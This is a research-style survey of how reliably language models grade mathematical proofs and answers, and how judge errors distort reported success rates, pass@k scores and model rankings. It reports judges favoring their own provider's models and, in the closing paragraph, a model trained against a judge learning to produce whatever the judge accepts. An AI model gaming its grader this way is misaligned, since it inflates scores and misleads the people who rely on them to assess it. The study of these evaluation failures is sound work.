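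Someone grading a whole solution has to decide whether a step is wrong and how much that matters. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four models mark 224 solutions by high school students, using a reference solution with points for each step. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on 38% of the solutions and was off by two marks or more on 29%. On a sample of 50, a second human marker matched the expert's mark on 82% and was never off by two or more.

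In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, which is twice the correct value. Gemini identified the mistake but gave credit for the later steps because they followed correctly from it, and awarded 11 marks out of 14. The expert awarded 2, because almost everything after the mistake was about the wrong function. How much credit to give for correct work after an error is partly a convention, and Gemini applied a much more generous one than the expert did. Mao and colleagues examined 64 solutions on which Gemini was off by two marks or more, and in 26 of them the disagreement was about the severity of an error.

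If success means a fully correct solution, Gemini and the expert agree here, because both found the solution faulty. They still disagree about other solutions. Another student gave the correct area of a triangle but skipped several required steps. Gemini assumed the student had done the missing algebra and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

The judges did better on solutions written by language models. Gemini matched the expert's mark on 68% of them and was off by two or more on 13%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was still off by two or more on 43%, compared with 49% for the students' work. The improvement seems encouraging for evaluators, who mostly grade models, but it's unclear how well it carries over to long solutions by the strongest current models. The solutions in this test came mainly from small, older models that Mao and colleagues had prompted to write like students.

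### Human and automatic scores for olympiad proofs

Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts graded each attempt. The team then had three models grade the same proofs, giving them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof. The table shows average totals out of 42 for six of the eleven models.

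| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 18.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 21.0 |

o3-mini's scores are close to useless, even for comparing models. It ranked QwQ first of the eleven, although the human graders gave QwQ barely a point. o4-mini came much closer to the human scores but favored OpenAI's models, including itself. It gave the four OpenAI models an average of 8.5 points too many, against 2.8 for the other seven. o3-mini, also from OpenAI, showed no such preference.

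A preference like this is hard to separate from the quality of the proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected expert grades for 435 proofs by three models and used the same models as judges. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many out of 7 but graded o3's proofs about right. DeepSeek-R1 also gave Gemini's proofs about a point too many, and o3's only 0.2 too many. Gemini's proofs therefore seem to look better than they are to other judges as well, and self-preference may explain only the rest of the extra points Gemini gave itself. o3 gave its own proofs slightly too few points.

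The proof judge that Luong and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better than the three USAMO judges at comparing models. Across 14 models, its average scores correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. The corresponding correlations for the USAMO totals, calculated from all eleven models, are 0.65 for o4-mini, 0.29 for Claude 3.7 and 0.18 for o3-mini.

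These correlations are weak evidence of accuracy on individual proofs or in absolute scores. A judge that gave every model exactly 10 points too many would still have a correlation of 1. Averaging over 30 problems also hides many errors on single proofs, since points wrongly given on one problem can offset points wrongly withheld on another. When Luong and colleagues had models sort single proofs into four categories, from incorrect to correct, the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The task was harder because the models had no reference solution or grading guidelines. The team used human grades for its main results.

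*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) relies on the same benchmark's automatic grader for most of its scores. Experts graded one full run each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without seeing the automatic scores, and their results were very similar to the grader's. Two runs are limited evidence, but they suggest that the grader remained accurate on proofs by a newer model.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) calculated success rates by counting a proof as a pass if it earned at least 6 of 7 points. The judges had a reference solution. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs about a hundredth as much to run, averaged 85.1% over four runs. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the human decision 71.5% of the time.

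Grayzel then ran three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs, 34% of which the human graders had passed. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Agreement | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 64% | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 72% | 84% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81% | 82% | 87% | 34% |
| Majority of the three | 91% | 74% | 86% | 42% |
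| Pass only if all three pass | 78% | 86% | 88% | 31% |

The measured success rate for the same proofs can thus be 31% or 51%, depending on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets the overall rate right because it passes roughly 60 incorrect proofs and fails a similar number of correct ones. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof gives the highest precision, but the human graders failed about one in seven of the proofs that met this requirement.

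Proofs with planted errors are harder to grade. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and inserted subtle errors, such as a lemma used without justification. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by its square, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. Two experts reached 0.76 on the 48 proofs. All 14 models scored below 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

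The planted errors probably make the test harsher than an ordinary evaluation, because most of each faulty proof still resembles the reference solution. The sample is also small, but the models were recent and some were far too lenient. Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi-K2.5 about 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Ospanov and colleagues improved some of these results by having the model argue for each possible grade and then rate the arguments repeatedly. This raised Gemini's kappa from about 0.46 to 0.63 but barely improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, which was already 0.66 with the best ordinary prompt.

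### What a marking scheme changes

A reference solution shows the judge one way to prove the result. A marking scheme, or rubric, lists the steps that earn points and the errors that lose them. For a USAMO problem about the roots of a polynomial, Ma and colleagues' scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighboring coefficients are zero, and 2 for proving the final lemma. A proof with a flawed final lemma can get at most 5 points. The judge still has to check the mathematics, but it no longer has to work out how much progress an incomplete proof represents.

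Ma and colleagues tested each kind of help separately. The figures are average errors in points out of 7.

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution. Without either, every judge gave too many points on average, from 0.9 too many for o3 to 2.6 for DeepSeek-R1. o3 gave 1.7 points too many to weak proofs, those that deserved 0 to 2, but gave strong proofs fewer points than it did when it had both the scheme and the solution. A judge without a scheme can therefore make weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

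Some of the improvement may have little to do with finding errors. The human graders had used the same marking schemes, and when Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its grades moved further from the human ones. Sharing a scheme thus helps partly because the judge then divides up the points more as these graders do. That is useful for predicting their scores, but it matters less if the evaluator only wants to know whether a proof is complete and correct.

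Marking schemes can also mislead a judge. Ma and colleagues reviewed cases where their best judge disagreed with the experts and found that it sometimes rewarded proofs for following the scheme's structure even though a central claim was false. Luong and colleagues saw their judge mark down correct proofs that took an unusual route. Researchers can instruct the judge to accept other valid methods. o3 was more accurate with this instruction than with a strict one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were more accurate when they had to follow the scheme closely.

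### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof, written in a formal language, against fixed logical rules. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody needs to judge the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean would also accept a proof of an easier theorem. Petrov and colleagues object that Lean rejects an otherwise sound proof over a minor error. This objection matters for partial credit, but less for a success rate that counts only complete proofs.

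Unlike the other methods, formal checking tests a model's skill at writing Lean as well as its mathematics. An evaluator could instead have the model write its proof in ordinary language and another model translate it. Ma and colleagues called such translation brittle in 2025, and Grayzel still expected in August 2026 that most proofs would need grading in natural language until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics. Translation also brings back some of the uncertainty that Lean removes, because the translator may introduce an error that makes Lean reject a correct proof, or fill a gap that makes it accept an incomplete one.

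## How judge errors move a reported success rate

The effect of a judge's errors on a given success rate depends only on how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones, whatever causes the errors. A judge with the same two acceptance rates for every model can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong model's.

### The formula and the crossing point

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. The judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%, so it accepts 95% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones. That makes 570 of the 600 correct answers and 12 of the 400 incorrect ones, or 582 in all, and the evaluator reports 58.2% instead of 60%. In symbols,

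p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term is the share of all answers that are correct and accepted, and the second is the share that are incorrect and accepted. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula in this form and says it also holds for win rates, where θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model.

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where J is Youden's J, here 0.92. The reported rate rises linearly from 3% for a model that gets everything wrong to 95% for a model that gets everything right. Each additional percentage point of true success adds 0.92 points to the reported rate.

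The error in the reported rate is the false acceptances minus the false rejections:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) − θ(1 − q₁).

The two errors cancel when θ = (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁). For this judge, that is 0.03/0.08, or 37.5%. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge inflates success rates below this point and deflates those above it. A weak model produces many incorrect answers that the judge might accept, while a strong model produces many correct ones that it might reject.

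| True success rate | Judged success rate | Difference (points) | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | +3.0 | 0% |
| 2% | 4.8% | +2.8 | 39% |
| 10% | 12.2% | +2.2 | 78% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 95% |
| 60% | 58.2% | −1.8 | 98% |
| 90% | 85.8% | −4.2 | 99.6% |

At the crossing point the rate is right, but the judge still makes about 19 mistakes of each kind per 1,000 answers.

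The crossing point depends only on the ratio between the two error rates. Halving both would halve the error in the reported success rate at every true rate but leave the crossing point at 37.5%. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The crossing point is then 75%, so most models would get inflated scores.

The crossing point varies just as widely among real graders. Based on the error rates in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, it is 67% for the LLM grader on MATH-500 but only 5% for the model that rarely accepted an incorrect answer. The rule-based checker on MATH-500 never accepted an incorrect answer, so its errors could only lower a score. Knowing that a judge makes mistakes therefore doesn't show whether a particular score is too high or too low.

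These calculations assume that the error rates don't change when the true success rate does. The formula is exact for any set of answers if q₁ and q₀ are the judge's average rates on that set.

### Hard benchmarks with few correct answers

A model could plausibly have a true success rate of 2% on a new and very difficult benchmark. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get 20 right and 980 wrong. The judge from the table would accept 19 of the correct answers and about 29 of the wrong ones. The reported rate would be more than twice the true rate, and only 39% of the accepted answers would be correct.

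Agreement gives no hint of this. It would be 97%, though a judge that rejected everything would reach 98%.

Sensitivity matters much less here, since correct answers can add at most 2 points to the reported rate. Sensitivity may well be lower on such a benchmark. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the judge in the example also rejected 49% of correct answers, the reported rate would fall only from 4.8% to 4.0%. It would still be double the true rate, and only about a quarter of the accepted answers would be correct.

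Evaluators of a hard benchmark most need a judge with a very low false acceptance rate. If 2% of answers are correct, the judge can accept only about 0.2% of the incorrect ones for nine in ten accepted answers to be correct.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. The judge accepted 6.9% of all the answers, while 7.8% were correct, so its errors lowered the score even though the model rarely succeeded. At these error rates, the judge would raise the score only if fewer than 0.4% of the answers were correct. Hard benchmarks are the most exposed to false acceptances, but whether their scores are inflated depends on the judge. This one had reference answers, and the team had removed multiple-choice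 questions, which a model can get right by luck.

### A legal benchmark

The strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* accepted 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers, while human raters accepted 72.0%. The human rate is well above the judge's crossing point, which is 17.6% given its error rates. The judge was also GPT-4o, so grading its own model's answers did not make it lenient overall.

On the same benchmark, the judge gave two much smaller models success rates of 6.6% and 6.8% when they had no legal documents to consult, both below the crossing point. The raters checked only GPT-4o's answers, so they did not measure the judge's error rates for these models. If the error rates were the same, a reported 6.5% would correspond to a true rate of about 4%, and the judge would have overstated the weakest results while understating the strongest by about 10 points.

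The prompt told the judge to accept an answer only if it was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive compared with the official reply. The judge tended to reject answers that were more detailed than a short official reply, which is hard to defend. It also tended to reject answers that were too brief, but there it may simply have read the prompt more strictly than the raters did. If the evaluator wanted complete answers, some of the 10-point gap comes from lenient raters rather than judge error.

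### Equal accuracy, different success rates

Two judges with the same accuracy can report different success rates. Suppose a judge gets a share e of its verdicts wrong, and a share s of those errors are false acceptances. False acceptances raise the reported rate by es and false rejections lower it by e(1 − s), so the net error is e(2s − 1). If 3.5% of verdicts are wrong, the reported rate is about 2.2 points too high when 81% of the errors are false acceptances, but only about 0.1 points too high when 52% are.

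These are the shares for the basic and the long prompt in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. The long prompt made the judges slightly less accurate, but it brought the average success rate much closer to the rate implied by the study's labels. Those labels came partly from the judges themselves.

Individual judges differ more than the averages do. The table shows the errors that four combinations of judge and prompt each made in 1,200 verdicts on the same model's answers. The last column is calculated from the study's error counts.

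| Judge and prompt | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections | Effect on success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, basic | 93.7% | 74 | 2 | +6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, long | 93.7% | 22 | 54 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, basic | 98.1% | 19 | 4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5, long | 97.0% | 18 | 18 | 0.0 |

The first two made 76 errors each, yet their reported success rates differ by 8.7 points, while the standard error from sampling 600 questions is at most about 2 points. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt was less accurate than DeepSeek V4 Pro with the basic prompt but got the overall rate right because its errors canceled out.

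That cancellation may not carry over to another model, because the share of errors that are false acceptances depends on how many answers are incorrect. For the judge with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity, that share is 97% when the true success rate is 2%, but only 6% when the true rate is 90%, so the same judge can look very lenient or strict. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best judges were false acceptances. If such a judge got 10% of its verdicts wrong, it would inflate the success rate by 2 to 3 points on that mix of answers, but the effect could be quite different on a harder or easier benchmark. Sensitivity and specificity are safer to apply to another test than the share of false acceptances, though they can change too.

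### At least one success in many attempts

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at each question. If they average the verdicts over all attempts, the formula still applies and the bias stays the same. Many also report pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines it as the average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that the grader accepts a single attempt at that problem, and reports results for up to 256 attempts. Because p includes wrongly accepted attempts, a single false acceptance can make a failed question count as solved.

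Consider a model that never answers correctly and a judge that accepts 3% of incorrect answers, independently each time. The judge rejects all 100 attempts at a question with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If one accepted attempt counts as solving the question, the evaluator reports that the model solves about 95% of the questions. The reported rate already passes 50% at 23 attempts per question.

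McFadyen and colleagues use the same calculation as a worst-case bound, and their experiment shows how the problem can arise. In one condition, the model could submit up to 999 answers to a question and was told after each one whether the judge had accepted it. The run ended with the first acceptance, so a single false acceptance would have stopped it and counted as a success. Another model stopped the run when three submissions in a row meant the same thing, so the tested model could not keep repeating itself. The tested model was meant to try new answers, but each new incorrect answer was another one the judge could wrongly accept.

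With one false acceptance in 2,186 incorrect answers, the bound is 4.5% after 100 submissions and 37% after 999. These figures are uncertain because they rest on a single error. The 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate extends to about 0.25%, which would raise the bound after 100 submissions to 22%. A judge that is accurate enough for single attempts can therefore still leave a lot of doubt about a score based on hundreds of attempts.

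*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each of its mathematics problems. If all 10,000 are incorrect, a judge that accepts one incorrect answer in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. The paper also warns that unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its output, are less thorough than proof checkers and can accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones.

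False rejections distort this measure much less, because a model that can solve the problem usually gets another correct answer accepted. If the reference answer is wrong, however, the judge rejects the correct answer every time, and more attempts help only if the model happens to produce the same wrong answer.

### Why later successes are less reliable

An answer that the judge accepts only after many rejections is more likely to be wrong than one it accepts at once, even though neither the model nor the judge changes between attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) attributes this to the difficulty of the remaining questions. The model solves most of the easy questions within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where most answers are incorrect.

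They model this with two kinds of programming task, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B on the benchmark HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The unit tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones.

On the first attempt, 16% of accepted programs are wrong. Of the tasks that go to a second attempt, 83% are hard, and 42% of the programs accepted on that attempt are wrong. The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to 58% on the third attempt and approaches 63% on later attempts, when almost all the remaining tasks are hard. With unlimited attempts, the tests eventually accept a program for every task, so the apparent success rate is 100%, but the accepted program is correct for only 72% of tasks. These percentages are calculated from the model's parameters.

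Stroebl and colleagues also found the pattern in real data. They used a more extensive set of tests to identify incorrect programs that had passed the original tests, and weaker models had a larger share of such programs. The models are old and the tasks are programming problems, but the mechanism only requires that questions differ in difficulty and that the grader sometimes accepts incorrect answers.

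Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, report a similar increase for mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one answer the grader accepted and one it rejected. Human experts then reviewed a sample of the accepted answers and judged 28% to be false acceptances on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight.

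Those percentages may be too high for an evaluation that grades only final answers. Rao and colleagues are also concerned with correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, and the experts may have counted some of these as false acceptances. Two LLM judges also reviewed the accepted answers and found the same upward trend, but they flagged at most about half as many false acceptances as the experts did. An LLM that rechecks another grader's successes may therefore miss many of the errors.

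### Requiring every attempt to succeed

An evaluator who cares about reliability may count a question as solved only if all eight of eight attempts succeed. This measure nearly eliminates false acceptances, because the judge would have to accept eight incorrect answers to the same question. But it increases false rejections. If the judge's sensitivity is 95%, a model that always answers correctly passes only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the questions. With the legal judge's sensitivity of 85%, it would pass 27%.

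The same judge grading the same model can therefore bias one measure upward and the other downward. Judge errors alone can produce a large gap between the "at least once" and "every time" rates, which would normally suggest an inconsistent model.

### Errors that repeat on the same question

These compounding effects are weaker if the judge often repeats its mistakes on the same question. A model may give the same wrong answer every time, and a judge that accepts it once will probably accept it again. In the extreme case, the judge accepts every wrong answer to 3% of the questions and no wrong answers to the rest. A model that never answers correctly then scores 3%, whether it gets one attempt or 100. In a milder case, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers to a tenth of the questions and no wrong answers to the rest. It still accepts 3% of wrong answers on average, but the model's score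 after 100 attempts is 10%, compared with 95% if the judge's errors were independent.

For a given average error rate, a judge's false acceptances raise the score more when they are independent than when they are concentrated on certain questions. Once the judge has accepted one wrong answer to a question, accepting more wrong answers to it can't raise the score further.

Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for answer checkers' failures across eight attempts at the same question, which is some evidence of how strongly such errors cluster. The correlation is 0 if mistakes on different attempts are unrelated and 1 if the checker makes the same mistake every time. They caution that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

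The next table applies this figure to an invented model that always solves the same 70% of the questions and never solves the rest, so its true success rate is 70% under every counting rule. The judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. In the middle column, the judge's error rate varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates between 0 and 1.

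| Counting rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.53 | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| At least one success in 8 | 76% | 72% | 67% |
| At least one success in 100 | 99% | 74% | 67% |
| All 8 attempts succeed | 46% | 62% | 67% |

Judge errors inflate the score much less when they are clustered than when they are independent. With a correlation of 0.53, they add 4 points to the score over 100 attempts instead of 29. The model that never succeeds would score about 13% instead of 95%, which is still far too high.

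Relying on the middle column for a particular evaluation would be risky, however. The correlation comes from answer checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and an LLM judge's false acceptances may cluster more or less than those errors do. The result also depends on how varied the model's answers are. The judge has many more new chances to make a mistake when the model is told of each rejection and tries something else than when it keeps repeating one wrong answer.

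## When comparisons and trends survive judge errors

A judge can rank models correctly even if it gets every success rate wrong. Whether the ranking is right depends mainly on how much the judge's error rates differ between the models or conditions being compared.

### Equal error rates

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% for every model it grades, so J is 0.75. The formula from the previous section becomes p = 15% + 0.75θ.

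| True success rate | Judged success rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% |

Every true step of 20 points appears as a step of 15. In general, if Δ stands for the difference between two models, the constant 15% cancels and

Δp = J × Δθ.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and compares the judge to a "linear filter" that scales true differences by J. As long as J is positive, judged rates rank any number of models in the correct order. The same is true for one model under several conditions, such as different prompts or amounts of thinking time. If J is zero, every model gets the same expected score, and if J is negative, the order reverses.

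An evaluator can rank two models correctly without knowing the judge's error rates, as long as those rates are the same for both models and the judge is better than chance. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that this guarantee covers yes-or-no grading but not scales with three or more levels. Suppose a proof can earn 0, 1 or 2 points. Model A always writes a half-finished proof worth 1 point. Model B earns 2 points on 45% of problems and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.9. The judge grades complete and worthless proofs perfectly but gives half-finished ones 0 points half the time. A's average falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.9, so the judge ranks the weaker model first even though it applies the same standard to both. Partial credit is therefore riskier than pass-or-fail grading for comparing models.

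### What equal error rates don't preserve

Judge errors change the ratios between success rates even when they leave the ranking intact. With the judge above, a doubling of the true success rate from 20% to 40% is reported as a 1.5-fold increase, from 30% to 45%. A model that halves its true failure rate from 20% to 10% appears to cut it by only 30%, from 25% to 17.5%.

Judge errors also distort growth rates. Suppose each new model doubles the success rate of the one before, from 2.5% to 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The judged rates are about 17%, 19%, 23%, 30% and 45%. The apparent growth from one model to the next rises from 11% to 50%, so steady exponential growth looks like acceleration. If the true rates rise in a straight line, the judged rates do too, but the slope is a quarter smaller.

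Judge errors also change when the success rate appears to cross a threshold. The judged rate reaches 50% when the true rate is 46.7%. If the true rate rises by one point a month, the evaluator will announce the 50% milestone more than three months early. The judged rate may never reach 95%, because the judge accepts only 90% of a perfect model's answers.

Smaller differences are also harder to tell from chance. If the sampling noise stays about the same, detecting a given true gap takes 1/J² times as many questions, here about 1.8 times. Suppose two models have true rates of 60% and 65%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each model gets its own questions, this takes about 1,470 questions per model with perfect grading and about 2,630 with this judge. Using the same questions for both models usually lowers both numbers.

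On very hard benchmarks, 1/J² greatly underestimates how many more questions an evaluator needs because of judge errors. To distinguish models with true rates of 2% and 4%, the evaluator would need about 1,140 questions per model with perfect grading and about 9,960 with this judge, nearly nine times as many. The judge wrongly accepts about 15% of the answers, and random variation in that number makes the small difference between the models hard to detect.

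Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest J for comparing models. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest J ranked the models best 75% of the time, while the judge with the highest agreement did so 68% of the time. The simulation assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for all models.

J doesn't capture the noise, however, which matters in one of Collot and colleagues' own examples. Judge A has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 97.5%, while Judge B has a sensitivity of 20% and makes no false acceptances. They prefer A because its J is 0.225 and B's is 0.20. But at the example's true rate of 20%, their error counts imply that A would need about a third more answers than B to detect the same small difference between two models, because A's false acceptances add noise. J is a good guide when the judges differ a lot, but choosing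 by J can favor the wrong one when they are close and successes are rare.

### How a ranking can reverse

Now suppose the error rates differ between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Agreement with human labels | 92% | 90.5% |
| Judged success rate | 56% | 59% |

Model A's true success rate is 5 points higher than the other model's, but its reported rate is 3 points lower. The judge doesn't look unreliable, since J is at least 0.80 for both models. Testing more questions would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

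The judged gap has three parts. B's true deficit of 5 points, multiplied by A's J of 0.85, contributes −4.25 points. The judge's higher sensitivity for B applies to the 55% of B's answers that are correct and adds 2.75 points. Its lower specificity for B applies to the other 45% and adds 4.5 points. Together they give B a judged lead of 3 points. Changes in sensitivity therefore affect strong models most, and changes in specificity affect weak models most.

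A much smaller difference in judge errors can make a close comparison wrong. If two models have true success rates of 51% and 49%, a judge with the same error rates on both and a J of 0.9 reports a lead of 1.8 points. That lead disappears if the judge's specificity is about 3.5 points lower for the weaker model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* directly tests whether error rates are equal. Two judges graded two models' reasoning for multiple-choice answers without seeing the final letters, and the study estimated J separately for each model.

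| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 12B | J for Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the differences between the two models could be due to chance. In biology, they are much too large to be chance, and Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma's answers carry almost no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also includes a case where assuming equal error rates gave a corrected comparison the wrong sign. These judges had a hard task and their J was low throughout, so judges given a reference answer may well be more consistent.

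Even equal values of J would not be enough. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity for one model, and 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity for another, has a J of 0.80 for both, but it scores the first model 10 percentage points higher when their true success rates are the same. An evaluator therefore has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Error rates that change along the trend

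A trend relates success to another variable, such as question difficulty, answer length, model strength or training time. If the judge's error rates also depend on that variable, part of the reported trend comes from those errors.

The best evidence on difficulty and model strength comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models solved problems from 12 benchmarks and graded one another's solutions without reference answers. Sensitivity fell steadily as problems got harder, while specificity showed no clear trend. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and they made more mistakes on hard problems. In 39% of the false rejections on the hard problems, the judge's own solution contained an error.

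A judge that rejects more correct answers on hard problems than on easy ones can make a model's performance seem to decline with difficulty more steeply than it does. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80% on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. The judge's sensitivity is 95% on the easy problems and 70% on the hard ones, and its specificity is 90% on both. The judged rates are 78% and 34%, a drop of 44 points instead of 40. If the sensitivity had stayed at 95%, the judged drop would have been 34 points.

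Difficulty can also distort comparisons between models, even if the judge ignores which model wrote an answer. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard problems. A weak model solves 40 easy and 5 hard ones, and a strong model solves 50 easy and 40 hard ones. With the same sensitivities as before, the judge accepts 92% of the weak model's correct answers but only 84% of the strong model's, because a larger share of the strong model's correct answers are to hard problems. This may help explain why a rule-based checker accepted fewer correct answers from the stronger models that Huang and colleagues tested.

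A judge that becomes less sensitive as models improve can hide progress near the top of a benchmark. Suppose three successive models have true success rates of 80%, 84% and 88%, while the judge's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90% to 85% and its specificity stays at 95%. The judged rates are 77.0%, 76.4% and 75.4%. Progress seems to have stopped, although the last model makes 40% fewer mistakes than the first.

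Model strength has a different effect on incorrect answers, which judges tend to reject less often when they come from stronger models. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for nearly all their judges and in all three subject areas they tested. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which makes the solution look sound.

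The effect on a trend could be large. Suppose a new version of a model still gets 60% of its answers right, but the reasoning behind its wrong answers has become more coherent. If the judge's sensitivity is 95% and its specificity falls from 68% to 17%, the judged success rate rises from 70% to 90% even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the two specificities come only from problems on which every model gave at least one wrong answer, and the judges had no reference answers. Polished arguments should also have less effect on a judge that only compares final answers.

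Judge errors can also favor the weaker model. A judge that grades by its own answers, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, tends to score weaker models too high and stronger ones too low. So an evaluator who knows only that one model is stronger can't tell which one the judge will favor.

Most of the evidence on answer length comes from preference judging. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalyzed GPT-4's choices between chatbot replies and estimated the effect of length when quality is equal. Their coefficient implies that a reply one standard deviation longer would win about 54% of otherwise even comparisons. A reply from the judge's own provider would win about 60%, though they give no confidence interval for this effect. These advantages are small in a single comparison, but they consistently favor the same models. It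 is less clear whether length has a similar effect on correctness verdicts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agents' actions that it reads, so an evaluator can't generally apply error rates measured on one agent to another. The paper's stated next step is to test how the length of these records affects real evaluations.

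Training against the judge is the most dangerous case, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. Suppose the true rate rises from 50% to 52% during training, while the false acceptance rate rises from 5% to 20% and the sensitivity stays at 95%. The judged rate then rises from 50% to 59%, and most of that 9-point gain comes from additional wrong answers that the judge accepts.

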